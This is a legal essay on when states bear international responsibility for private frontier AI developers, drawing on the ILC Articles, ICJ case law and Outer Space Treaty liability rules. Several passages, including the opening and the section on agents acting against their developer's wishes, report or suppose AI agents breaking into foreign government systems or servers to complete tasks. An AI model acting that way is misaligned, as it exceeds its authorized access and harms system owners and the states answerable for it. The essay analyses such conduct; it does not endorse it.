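# State Responsibility for Private Frontier AI Developers under International Law

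## How a state comes to answer for a private company

State responsibility means the legal consequences a state bears when it breaks an international obligation. The state must stop the breach and repair the injury, and the injured state may sometimes retaliate with countermeasures. These rules developed around governments, armies and police forces, but the most capable general-purpose AI models come from private companies, known as frontier AI developers or AI labs. These companies now release agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. If an agent breaks into a foreign government's system, as an OpenAI agent did to an Australian government portal in 2026, the company may face claims under national law. Whether its host state, meaning the state in whose territory or under whose jurisdiction the developer works, has broken international law is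 a separate question.

International law has no legislature. States make most of their obligations themselves, either by treaty, which binds only the parties, or through customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. A state can also bind itself by a public promise, as France did in the 1970s when it said it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests. Judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN court in The Hague that hears disputes between states, bind only the parties to each case, but governments and other courts treat the court's opinions as the best available statement of custom. Three of its judgments have shaped most of the law on when a state is responsible for private conduct.

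The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out the general rules on state responsibility. The Commission (ILC) is the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law. Its text, usually called the 2001 Articles, is not a treaty, but it carries weight because much of it records customary international law. The International Court of Justice has confirmed this for the main attribution rules.

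Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. Attribution is the step by which the law treats the conduct of a person or body as the state's own. The Articles contain detailed tests for attribution but almost nothing on what states must or must not do. The Commission left that to what it calls primary rules, which are the treaties and customs on subjects such as embassies, genocide and pollution. A government with a complaint about a foreign AI lab therefore needs a primary rule from outside the Articles as well.

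Article 2 itself requires neither damage nor fault. The International Law Commission's draft commentary (2001) explains that whether either is needed depends on the primary rule. A state that agrees by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches the treaty by failing to enact it, even if no other party is harmed, whereas genocide requires intent. Inaction can also be wrongful. The Corfu Channel case (1949) arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held Albania responsible, without having to find that it had laid the mines, because it knew, or must have known, that they were there and warned nobody.

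### Attribution and the state's own failure

Corfu Channel points to the central distinction in this subject. A host state may answer for a company because the company's conduct counts as the state's own, or because the state's officials failed to take the care that some rule required of them. In the second case, the company's conduct stays private and the wrong is the officials' omission. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The receiving state does not answer for the seizure itself, but it does answer if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building or to regain control of it. The distinction is an old one. After gunmen murdered members of a border commission on Greek territory in 1923, a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable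 measures to prevent it and to pursue the culprits. Legal scholarship still separates responsibility for negligence from responsibility by attribution of private persons' conduct (Besson, 2023, *Due Diligence in International Law*).

Whether a state has breached a duty depends on the kind of duty. Under an obligation of result, a state must bring about a given outcome and is in breach if it does not. Under an obligation of conduct, it must make proper efforts. For example, the European Court of Human Rights said in 1988 that a state must take reasonable measures so that lawful demonstrations can proceed peacefully, but cannot guarantee that they will. Due diligence is the standard of care a state must show in preventing harm, and harm can still occur when a state meets it.

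The line between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is not sharp. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison without his knowing of the trial. The European Court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but decided the case by examining what more Italy could have done. The Commission therefore treats the distinction as an aid in determining whether a breach has occurred and attaches no direct consequences to it.

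The leading authority on duties of conduct is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), better known as the Bosnian Genocide case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the "safe area" of Srebrenica and massacred over 7,000 Muslim men. Bosnia had already brought a case under the Genocide Convention against the neighbouring state that became Serbia. According to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, a note from the American Society of International Law, Serbia argued in part that the killers belonged to the army of a separate Bosnian Serb entity. The Court accepted that the massacre was not Serbia's act but found that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide.

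Both findings can stand because, as paragraph 430 of the judgment explains, the duty to prevent is one of conduct. A state need not succeed, but it must use all means reasonably available to it, and it is responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. It cannot escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed, since the combined efforts of several states might have worked.

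Two features of the Bosnian Genocide case limit what a state injured by an AI lab could draw from it. First, the International Court of Justice was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, and it expressly declined to lay down a general rule for every obligation to prevent something. Second, Bosnia had to prove that Serbian efforts would have prevented the genocide to get compensation, though not to establish that Serbia had breached its duty. The Court found that nobody had proved this, so money was not the appropriate form of reparation. If a foreign company's AI agent broke into a claimant's network, the claimant could likewise win a declaration that the host state was careless but receive no payment for the damage.

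A state can also have a duty to pay for damage when it has broken no rule. The Articles do not cover this liability without breach, which needs a primary rule of its own. The International Law Commission gives the example of a state that lawfully takes property for a public purpose, where only a refusal to pay compensation would be wrongful.

### Organs of state and companies with public powers

International law does not attribute private conduct to a state merely because the person or company is connected with it by nationality, residence or incorporation, though in theory it could. The Commission gives two reasons: responsibility should attach to what the state does as an organization, and people who act on their own account should keep their autonomy. The exceptions form a closed list. Outside that list, a state answers for private conduct only if it has specifically undertaken to do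 so, as parties to the Outer Space Treaty have done in Article VI for private space activities. Assuming no such undertaking covers AI labs, a lab's conduct is attributable to a state only if it meets one of the general tests.

Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts, police forces, and provincial and local authorities. National law normally settles which bodies are organs, though a state cannot avoid responsibility by denying that status to a body that acts as one. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a group can be equated with a state organ if it acts in complete dependence on the state and is merely its instrument, but regarded this as exceptional. The Bosnian Serbs did not meet this test, despite the money and weapons they received, because their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy and kept some real independence.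 A commercial AI lab that chooses its own research, customers and release dates is further from meeting the test than they were.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Their conduct is attributed to the state when they are using that authority, and ownership is not decisive. In the International Law Commission's illustration, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers and for itself when it sells tickets. A private security firm acts for the state when its staff detain and discipline prisoners. An AI lab would act for the state if a statute gave it the power, for example, to decide visa applications or to inspect its competitors' models and order them off the market. This would apply only to those functions, and any consumer agent the lab also sold would remain a private product.

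Ordinary regulation does not bring a company within Article 5. The Commission says that a law must specifically authorize conduct as an exercise of public authority, and that permitting an activity as part of the general regulation of the community is not enough. A state could require safety tests, demand incident reports and license every new model before release, and the company's conduct would still be its own. The regulator, however, is a state organ, so its decision to license a dangerous model or ignore a warning is an act of the state, and the only question is whether that act breaches an international obligation. Informal pressure on companies is also an act of the state. The Commission cites a 1988 trade dispute over Japanese semiconductors as support for the view that administrative "guidance" to the private sector is clearly attributable to the state that gives it.

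Licensing a company does not make the government responsible for everything the company does, so a government need not avoid supervising its labs for that reason.

### Instructions, direction and control

Most realistic arguments for attributing a lab's conduct to a state would rely on Article 8, under which a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct complained of. A general relationship between the government and the company is insufficient.

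The International Court of Justice set this standard in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government and who, Nicaragua alleged, committed atrocities against civilians. The Court refused Nicaragua's request to treat all contra conduct as American. It found that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended heavily on its sponsor, did not show that the United States had directed the atrocities, which the contras could well have committed on their own. To make the United States responsible for any atrocities, Nicaragua had to prove that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own support to the rebels, and for a few acts in which it had taken a direct part.

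The appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this standard too strict. In *Tadić* (1999) it held that overall control was enough for organized armed forces, which meant that a state had to take part in planning and supervising their military operations, not just finance and equip them. It saw no reason for international law to require a high threshold in every circumstance. The ILC replied that the tribunal was deciding a different question, concerning individual criminal guilt and whether an armed conflict was international. In the Bosnian case the International Court of Justice firmly endorsed effective control, which a claimant must establish for each operation. It objected that the looser test stretched the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility almost to breaking point. Bosnia could not show that Belgrade had instructed or directed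 the killings at Srebrenica.

The disagreement matters less for AI labs than one might expect. A government that subsidizes a lab's computing power, buys its products in bulk and lobbies for it abroad is financing and equipping the lab, which satisfies neither test. The facts that would change the result are narrower and concern particular operations.

A state most clearly answers for a private company's conduct when it orders that conduct. If officials use emergency powers to make a lab hack a foreign ministry's network with its model, the intrusion is the state's act. It does not matter that the company is private, or whether hacking is a governmental activity. An order to delay a release or hand over a model for testing is also attributable to the state, but as the act of the officials who gave it. Such an order does not make the company's other operations the state's.

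Whether a lab's conduct under a government contract is attributable to the state depends on the contract's terms. A contract to penetrate a named foreign system counts as an instruction from the state, whereas a general contract to supply a ministry with a chatbot only makes the state a customer. Harder cases lie in between, such as when an agency hires a lab to probe the agency's own defences and the lab's AI agent strays into a foreign network. The International Law Commission proposes asking whether the unauthorized conduct was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. It adds that a state which gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not, in general, assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. In this example, the conduct would probably not be attributed to the state, though it might be if the agency had told the lab to follow every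 connection it found.

State ownership alone does little to make a state responsible for a company's conduct. International law treats companies as separate from their shareholders unless the corporate form is a device for fraud or evasion. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, set up after the 1979 revolution, applied this rule to Iranian state companies. It declined to attribute the state oil company's seizure of property to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to bring the seizure about. It did attribute conduct to the state where the evidence showed the government using its shareholding in a company to achieve a particular result. A state that took a tenth of a lab's shares, or all of them, would therefore not be responsible for the lab's AI agents on that ground alone, but it would be if it used its votes on the board to have an agent deployed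 against a foreign target.

A private lab working for its own customers thus stays outside Article 8, and critics see results of this kind as a sign that the law is outdated. *State Responsibility in Crisis* (Allinson, 2026) argues that the rules assumed disputes between two states, identifiable actors and discrete wrongful acts, and that they are now hard to apply to private contractors, cyber operations and AI-supported systems. *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations* (Friškovec, 2026) reports that other contributors to the same symposium blame the failure to deal with non-state actors, while some blame vague primary rules. For AI labs, vague primary rules seem to be the bigger problem. A looser control test would cover governments that steer their labs but not those that leave them alone, which is the ordinary situation. Those governments can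 be held responsible only through a clear duty to take care.

### Endorsement after the event

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes attributable to a state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The Tehran Hostages case is an example. In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and held its staff. The Court ruled in 1980 that the militants had at first acted for themselves, and that Iran was then responsible only for failing to protect the embassy and to end the occupation. Ayatollah Khomeini later announced that the occupation would continue, to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court ruled that this decision made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state.

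The International Law Commission does not treat a state's acknowledgement or praise of private conduct as adoption. The state must identify the conduct and clearly and unequivocally make it its own, through words or actions. It may adopt only part of the conduct. A minister who calls a lab's agent a triumph of national engineering does not thereby adopt the agent's conduct. But suppose a government learned that the agent had opened a way into a foreign ministry's files, and ordered the company to keep it open so that government officials could read them. That government's position would be close to Iran's in the second phase of the Tehran hostage crisis.

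The Commission says a state can also adopt conduct that it disapproved of and tried to prevent, provided it clearly intends to accept responsibility. A host state could do this to calm a diplomatic dispute after an AI incident, and its acceptance would apply retroactively if unqualified. Its lawyers would word any apology carefully, because the wording could affect whether the state had adopted the conduct. A payment made expressly without admission of responsibility, for example, would not amount to adoption.

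### An agent that acts against its developer's wishes

None of these tests mentions software. The International Law Commission reasoned in 2001 that a state can act only through people, so every act of a state must involve something that people did or failed to do. On that view an AI agent cannot itself represent a state, and the law has to look to the people who built it, deployed it or failed to stop it. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, supports this approach. She writes that AI systems can behave unpredictably and escape direct human control but remain the product of human choices about goals, data and design. She argues from this that a state can be responsible before any deployment if it fails to ensure that the systems it develops or buys comply with its obligations. Her subject is armed forces, and although she regards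 many of her arguments as relevant to AI outside them, this one concerns systems that a state develops or buys, and it does not easily extend to a product that a private company builds for its own customers.

When the company acts for itself, the agent's disobedience does not affect attribution, because the state did not control the company.

If a company has a link with the state, the legal effect of its disobeying instructions depends on the type of link. For organs and for companies exercising public powers, Article 7 attributes conduct to the state even when the conduct exceeds authority or contravenes instructions. In the Caire case, the classic authority, two Mexican officers shot a French national after failing to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means it gave them. Spain had defended a similar rule in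 1898, arguing that there would otherwise be no practical way to prove whether an agent had followed orders. This argument also applies well to software. If a lab were screening travellers under statutory powers and its system wrongly detained foreign diplomats, the state could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the model's output had departed from its prompt.

Under Article 8, the International Law Commission attributes conduct to a state that had effective control of the operation, even if particular instructions were ignored. If the state only gave lawful instructions, attribution depends on whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or went beyond it. Nobody has tested how this applies to an AI agent, and it could go either way. An agent that breaks into a server to finish a research task has done something its principal never wanted, which suggests that the conduct went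 beyond the mission. But the agent broke in solely to complete the mission, so the conduct could also fairly be called incidental.

If the claim is that the host state failed to take care, the agent's disobedience is relevant to what the state's officials could have foreseen. The International Court of Justice held in the Bosnian case that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. If host states have a comparable duty, a government might reasonably argue that it could not have foreseen the first incident in which an agent ignored its developer and entered a foreign computer system. It could hardly argue this after the developer had reported several such incidents to its regulator.

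## Space law: authorizing and supervising private launches

States can agree by treaty to take on more responsibility for private companies than the general rules require, and they did so for outer space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges governments to authorize and supervise the companies that launch rockets and operate satellites. Most space lawyers think it also makes a government responsible for whatever those companies do in space, no matter how careful its officials were. A minority think the article adds only the duty to authorize and supervise. No international court has had to choose between these views.

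### A compromise between Moscow and Washington

Von der Dunk (2011) recounts in *The Origins of Authorisation* that when the UN began drafting rules for space, the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out, while the United States wanted to allow for them. The dispute mattered little in practice at the time. Only a handful of governments could afford space missions, and even the United States set up a government-driven monopoly, Comsat, to run its communications satellites. Neither side wanted to lose the whole legal regime over the point. Robison, in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment*, cites a 1963 UN record in which the Soviet Union agreed to consider private activity if a state controlled it and bore international responsibility for it.

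The UN General Assembly put this bargain into a declaration in December 1963, and four years later the Outer Space Treaty made it binding in almost the same words. The American draft of the treaty had no comparable article. Dembling and Arons, then lawyers at NASA, recalled in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967) that the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet text after changing "bodies corporate" to "entities", and that debate on private activities then ended.

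The negotiators therefore left little evidence of what they thought the words meant. The Soviet lawyers Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov wrote in a monograph on space law that a state which lets private companies into space is making an internal choice, and that other states should have to deal only with its government.

### The wording of Article VI

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out (United Nations, 2002). States are also responsible for ensuring that these activities conform to the treaty. The activities of non-governmental entities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". International organizations share responsibility with their member states.

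The term "non-governmental entities" is the easiest to interpret. It covers companies, universities and charities, and the United States asked for it because "corporate" was too narrow.

"National activities" is much harder, because neither this treaty nor any later one defines it. Von der Dunk distinguishes three schools of thought:

- Some experts read the phrase as the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. They point to Article IX, which refers to activities planned by a state "or its nationals".
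- Others limit it to activities for which the state is a launching state, meaning that it launched the object, procured the launch, or lent its territory or facility. This would match the separate rules on paying for damage. It fails when a company buys a satellite already in orbit, since the buyer's state had no part in the launch.
- The remaining school asks whether the state has jurisdiction, so that it answers for what it has the legal power to control, either because people act from its territory or because they are its nationals.

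Von der Dunk finds some support for the jurisdiction test in a UN resolution on satellite television and in the 1979 Moon Agreement, which few states have joined.

Several states often meet the jurisdiction test at once. Robison's example is Sea Launch, a Cayman Islands company that fired rockets from a floating platform. Its four corporate partners were Boeing of the United States, RSC Energia of Russia, Kvaerner of Norway and NPO Yuzhnoye of Ukraine. By Robison's count, the usual tests could make all four partners' home states responsible, along with the customer's state and possibly the United Kingdom, since the Cayman Islands are a British territory. How much each partner did makes no difference under any of the tests. Von der Dunk is less worried, because states deal with overlapping jurisdiction all the time.

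The treaty does not define "the appropriate State Party" either. The 1963 declaration used "the State concerned", and United Nations papers show that a working group was still using that phrase in August 1966. The final wording is singular, which might suggest that each activity has only one supervisor. Robison rejects this reading because companies could then choose the laxest government. Most writers accept that the appropriate states include the one with jurisdiction over the space object, which under Article VIII is the state that has the object on its register. Capurso (2024), in *Private Space Activities*, argues that the status must be transferable between states, because companies now sell satellites in orbit to buyers in countries that never launched them.

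The word "continuing" in Article VI's "authorization and continuing supervision" means that a government must keep supervising a launch after approving it. The treaty sets no other standard. It does not require safety tests, reporting or inspection, or specify how quickly a regulator must react when something goes wrong. States have set their own rules through licensing laws, and Robison cites a count of at least 26 states that regulate space activities. *Scoping National Space Law* (von der Dunk, 2019) describes Article VI as the main international obligation behind these laws.

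### Two readings

On the traditional reading, Article VI treats private space activity as the state's own, so a company's breach of the treaty is the state's breach. The space lawyer Bin Cheng gave this reading its standard form, and it remains the majority view. *Democracy's Final Frontier* (McDonald, 2025) calls the article a special rule of attribution that displaces the ordinary tests of instructions, direction and control.

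The supervision reading is narrower. Curtis Schmeichel, who proposed it in a 2010 book, takes "national activities" to mean "activities of the nation". A private mission is a national activity only if it is attributable to the state under the general rules, for example because officials directed it. For every other private mission, the state must authorize and supervise it, and these duties are obligations of conduct. Capurso reaches a similar result by treating Article VI as a duty of due diligence.

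Space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson compares the two readings in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) and thinks both are legally arguable. Cheng relied on the phrase "non-governmental entities". If national activities were only those that the general rules already attribute to the state, the phrase would be redundant and Article VI would merely repeat custom. He also noted that treaties often oblige states to ensure that private parties comply, and that such clauses create only a duty of care. Article VI contains such a clause, but "and" joins it to a separate acceptance of responsibility, which must therefore mean something more.

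Schmeichel and other supporters of the supervision reading reply that a contractor acting on a space agency's instructions is also a non-governmental entity, so the phrase "non-governmental entities" has some effect on their reading too. Repeating custom was also less pointless in 1967 than it seems now, since the International Law Commission did not finish its articles on state responsibility until 2001. Supporters add that Article II uses "national appropriation", which many take to mean appropriation by states, and that the drafters wrote "nationals" in Article IX when they meant private persons. Schmeichel also doubts that states would have departed so far from general law in a treaty of basic principles with almost no discussion.

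Steven Bartz, who builds on Schmeichel's work, notices that Article VI uses the word "national" when it imposes responsibility but not when it requires supervision, and he infers that the two duties have different scopes. Nelson thinks this may just be loose drafting. For example, the treaty refers to "international organizations" in one article and "international intergovernmental organizations" in another, and nobody supposes they differ.

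State practice favours the traditional reading, though less clearly than its supporters suggest. They cite licensing laws, such as New Zealand's, that apply to a country's companies even when they launch abroad. But the supervision reading would also require such laws, because the duty to supervise covers private activities in general. Better evidence would be a government accepting responsibility for a treaty breach by a company it had supervised properly, and there seems to be no such case.

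### A weapon test on the Moon

Suppose a company obtains a licence to test drilling equipment on the Moon. The regulator studies the designs, inspects the lander and monitors its signals after launch. But the company has falsified the designs, and once on the Moon it fires a prototype weapon. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids testing any type of weapon on celestial bodies.

On the traditional reading, the state has breached Article IV because the company's test counts as the state's own, and the regulator's care is no defence. Another government can demand an end to the tests and reparation for any injury. On the supervision reading, the test remains a private act, and the state has breached the treaty only if its authorization or supervision was inadequate. The complaining government must identify something the officials should have done, and in this example it would probably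 fail.

Nelson concludes that the two readings will usually lead to the same result. He uses the example of a state that authorizes an arms manufacturer to test weapons on the Moon, or fails to notice the tests. A state cannot lawfully authorize what the treaty forbids it to do, and its failure to notice would itself suggest poor supervision. His conclusion seems right when officials knew or should have known about the violation. The readings differ when the regulator was careful, and they also differ in who has to prove what. On the supervision reading, a foreign government needs evidence about the regulator's conduct, and most of that evidence is in the regulator's own files.

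A somewhat similar case occurred in 2019, when SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit organization, sent a lander called Beresheet to the Moon on an American rocket and it crashed there. An American foundation had put thousands of dormant tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive extreme conditions, into a capsule on board without declaring them to the American launch regulator. Article IX requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies, and the tardigrades probably do not amount to that. If they did, Israel would be in breach on the traditional reading, and arguably the United States too. On the supervision reading, a breach would depend on whether either government should have asked more about the cargo.

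The traditional reading also closes a loophole. Article VI requires only "national activities" to conform to the treaty, so under the supervision reading a purely private mission might not have to conform at all. According to Völkerrechtsblog, commercial providers now account for 70% of launches. Nelson answers that supervision would catch most violations anyway.

Critics object to the side effects of the traditional reading, one of which is that it makes officials slow to approve anything new. In 2016 Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, suggested that worries about supervision and responsibility were holding up novel missions. Robison objects that it is also unfair. His example is Planetary Resources, an American company that planned to mine asteroids and in which the government of Luxembourg had invested. On the traditional reading, the United States is responsible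 for the company while Luxembourg shares in the gains. Robison would ask instead which government controls the company. But an investment alone does not show control under the general rules, so his approach could easily leave neither government responsible.

The traditional reading may also let companies help create customary law, because states create that law through their conduct and the reading treats a company's conduct as the state's own. The legal scholar M.J. Durkee calls this "attributed lawmaking". McDonald objects that companies would then shape rules that do not bind them directly, and that nobody chose them to represent the public. These objections are a reason for caution about using the traditional reading to decide what counts as state practice, but a weaker reason for letting a state escape responsibility, since a company's act could be attributed to the state for one purpose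 and not the other.

### From treaty to launch licence

Whichever reading is right, a government can meet its duty to authorize and supervise only through national law. When SpaceX launched its own Starlink internet satellites from Florida around 2020, for example, each launch needed a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under a 1984 statute that also covers American companies launching from abroad. The FAA checked whether the flight was safe and whether it threatened national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. A launch could go ahead only if the expected number of casualties among the public was no more than one in 10,000.

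The FAA then reviewed the payload, consulting other departments, including State and Defense. It could stop a launch if the payload endangered the public or put the United States in breach of its obligations. But it did not review satellites that another agency already regulated. Communications satellites need radio frequencies, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated them. The FCC licensed Starlink's frequencies and orbits and examined the plans for disposing of its old satellites.

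The FAA's authority over the launch ended soon after the rocket released its cargo. From then on, the supervision that Article VI requires came mainly from the FCC, a communications regulator, through the conditions of its radio licence. The FCC could fine the company or withdraw the licence, and in 2022 it cut the time that satellites in low orbit may stay up after their missions from 25 years to five. But no US agency had general authority to order a private satellite out of another object's way. The US military tracked objects and sent warnings, and the operator decided what to do.

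The gap is wider for missions that fall outside every agency's authority, such as refuelling satellites or mining the Moon. In 2016 the FAA approved a lunar lander planned by the American company Moon Express, which never flew, by stretching its payload review and relying partly on the company's voluntary commitments. The White House had asked Congress that year for a system for authorizing such missions, and a presidential order of August 2025 told the Commerce Department to propose one.

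Laura Montgomery, a former FAA lawyer, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not bind companies until Congress legislates, and that Congress need not regulate every new activity. Goehring defends the obligation to authorize and supervise private space activities against this challenge. Montgomery may be right that the treaty does not bind companies directly under American law, but the United States still owes that duty to other states, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty.

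In December 2017 the FCC refused to license four tiny satellites made by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket the next month, and the FCC later fined it $900,000. Capurso discusses the case among activities conducted without or beyond authorization. On the supervision reading, the United States has a fair defence, since its law required a licence and the regulator refused one, then fined the company for launching anyway. On the traditional reading, the satellites were still an American activity, and the United States would have been responsible for any breach of the treaty they caused.

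Capurso's other American case concerns DISH Network, a television company. In 2022 one of its old satellites ran short of fuel, and DISH left it well below the disposal orbit its licence required. The following year DISH paid the FCC $150,000 in a settlement. The FCC acted only after the satellite was stranded. Continuing supervision may have to include checks on things like fuel reserves while there is still time to act.

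### China's complaint about Starlink

China publicly invoked Article VI in December 2021, in a note to the UN Secretary-General about Starlink satellites. It reported that its space station had moved to avoid approaching Starlink satellites twice that year, in July and October. Three astronauts were on board each time. China complained that in the October encounter the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and that its strategy was unknown. It cited the duty in Article V to report dangers to astronauts, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the note to all parties, and reminded them that Article VI makes states responsible for the activities of non-governmental entities.

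China did not claim that American officials had steered the satellites, and on the traditional reading it did not need to. It addressed the United States rather than SpaceX, as the Soviet negotiators had intended. The United States replied in January 2022 that it had not calculated a significant probability of collision in either case, and that neither had met its criteria for an emergency warning. It did not argue that SpaceX was a private company for which it had no responsibility.

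This is only modest evidence for the traditional reading, because a government could send the same reply if it thought it owed only supervision. On either reading, Article VI determines which state must answer, but the complaining state still has to identify a rule that was broken. A close approach without a collision does not clearly breach any rule. China's best argument would have been under Article IX, which requires states to have "due regard" to each other's interests and to consult before an activity by their nationals that they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference. China did not pursue the matter beyond the note, and no tribunal considered it.

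### The state of the software developer

Starlink satellites use automated software to avoid collisions. When software decides where a spacecraft goes, the operator's state is responsible to the same extent as it would be for a human controller, because Article VI applies to activities, whether a person or a program makes the decisions. In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, von der Dunk expects advanced AI to make it increasingly doubtful that humans are the ultimate decision-makers, but the operator's state would stay responsible even then. In the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group likewise treats a collision-avoidance system as part of the satellite operation it serves.

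Stefan-Michael Wedenig argues in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that the state of the company that wrote the software is also responsible. He says writers generally agree that work on Earth counts as an activity in outer space if it is primarily and intentionally directed there. In his view, developing specialized AI for spacecraft meets that test. He considers the activity "national" because the developer works under the state's jurisdiction, and only that state can effectively authorize and supervise the developer. He concludes that the state bears direct responsibility under Article VI. Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, argue more cautiously that the article's wording is open enough to potentially include the developer's state, and that this state is generally best placed to control how the software is made.

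The working group at the International Institute of Space Law was divided. One member agreed that the developer's state could be responsible, particularly if only that state can supervise maintenance and updates. Others would assign responsibility to the state that deploys and controls the spacecraft. The group's report also includes the objection that AI is a component, like a camera, a solar panel or an engine, and that making a component is not a space activity. Japan took a similar view when states were negotiating the separate rules on payment for damage, saying that manufacturing a space object did not by itself amount to taking part in its launch.

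The comparison with a solar panel is not quite fair, because a manufacturer has no control over a panel after selling it, while a software company may keep updating a program that flies a satellite. A faulty update could cause a collision years after launch. Wedenig's argument is strongest for software that the developer keeps updating and weaker for software sold outright, because the operator then decides how to test it and when to switch it off.

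His claim that only the developer's state can supervise is also too strong. Officials in the operator's country cannot inspect a foreign software company, but they can refuse to license a satellite until the operator shows that its software is safe. They can also require the operator to obtain test results and access rights from the developer by contract. The developer's state is well placed to supervise, but this does not show that the treaty already gives it that role.

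Even if Wedenig is right, it is not obvious what the developer's state would be responsible for. If software written in one country flies another country's satellite into a space station, the harm comes from operating the satellite, and writing the software breached no rule of the treaty. Wedenig would also need to show that the satellite's conduct is attributable to the developer's state as well, and the words "national activities" do not establish that. The supervision reading is simpler, because the developer's state would be responsible for failing to supervise the developer, provided that writing the software was a space activity.

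That proviso excludes most frontier AI developers. Wedenig's argument covers specialized software intended for use in space. If a satellite operator adapts a general-purpose model to fly its spacecraft, the company that trained the model did not direct its work toward space, so even on Wedenig's view Article VI would not make the company's state responsible for that work. Article VI might apply if the company itself adapted the model for the operator's mission, since that work would be aimed at space.

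## Who pays when a private launch causes damage

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty matters when a company's conduct breaks a rule. If a private rocket wrecks a building in another country, separate rules that are easier on the victim govern compensation. The state the company launched from owes compensation even if the launch was lawful, the company took every precaution and the regulator did its job. International law has few other examples of liability without breach.

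### Launching states

Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is liable to other parties for damage that a space object causes if it launched the object, if it procured the launch, or if the object was launched from its territory or facility. The article requires neither fault nor a wrongful act, which the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* describes as striking. It also does not specify what defences a state has or how its liability relates to its responsibility under Article VI. States filled in much of the detail in the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention).

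Under the Convention, a state in any of these positions is a launching state. A launch from its territory is enough, so a SpaceX flight from Texas makes the United States a launching state even though the rocket is private. India became a launching state when the American start-up Swarm launched unlicensed satellites on an Indian rocket. It is less clear whether the United States "procured" that launch, since its regulator had tried to prevent it. The Convention does not specify whether a private customer's purchase of a launch counts as procurement by its government, and it has no procedure for transferring launching-state status when a company sells a satellite in orbit.

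"Launching" includes an attempted launch, and "space object" includes the rocket and its parts, so the Convention covers fragments of a rocket that explodes minutes after lift-off. Damage means death, injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. The Convention applies only to space objects, so a government cannot claim under it when an AI agent enters its network.

### Damage on the ground

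Article II of the Liability Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to show that it suffered damage, that a space object caused it, and that the other state was a launching state. It does not have to show that officials or the company were careless, or that the launch counts as an act of the state. Nor does it have to prove that better efforts would have prevented the harm, as Bosnia had to for compensation over Srebrenica.

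The launching state's only defence is that the claimant, or someone it represents, caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose. The state loses this defence if its activity violated international law. A breach does not otherwise affect a claim for ground damage.

Compensation must restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage, and the Convention sets no upper limit. When several states take part in a launch, each is liable for the whole sum, so the victim can collect from any of them. The state that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

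### Fault in orbit

When one launching state's space object damages another's anywhere but on the Earth's surface, Article III makes the first state liable only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible". The drafters did not define fault, and there are no binding traffic rules in orbit to judge it by.

If the Starlink satellite that China complained about had hit the Chinese space station in October 2021, China would have had to prove fault by the United States or SpaceX. If a human controller had chosen the satellite's manoeuvres, China could have asked what the controller knew and which warnings the controller ignored. When software chooses the manoeuvre, the claimant has to look for an earlier human failing, because a program is not a person and cannot be at fault. Engineers may have skipped a test or left a known defect in place, or managers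 may have let the satellite manoeuvre near a crewed station without telling its operator. The evidence of such failings is in the company's files, which the Convention gives a claimant no right to see.

If engineers trained the system on data instead of writing its rules by hand, even they may be unable to explain the manoeuvre. The company could then show that it tested the system carefully, and the victim would get nothing under the ordinary meaning of fault. When the supplier is foreign, the launching state can also argue that the supplier made the mistake and that the state is not responsible for the supplier. A tribunal could treat an unexplained manoeuvre as evidence of fault, but the Convention does not require this, and no tribunal has ever applied Article III.

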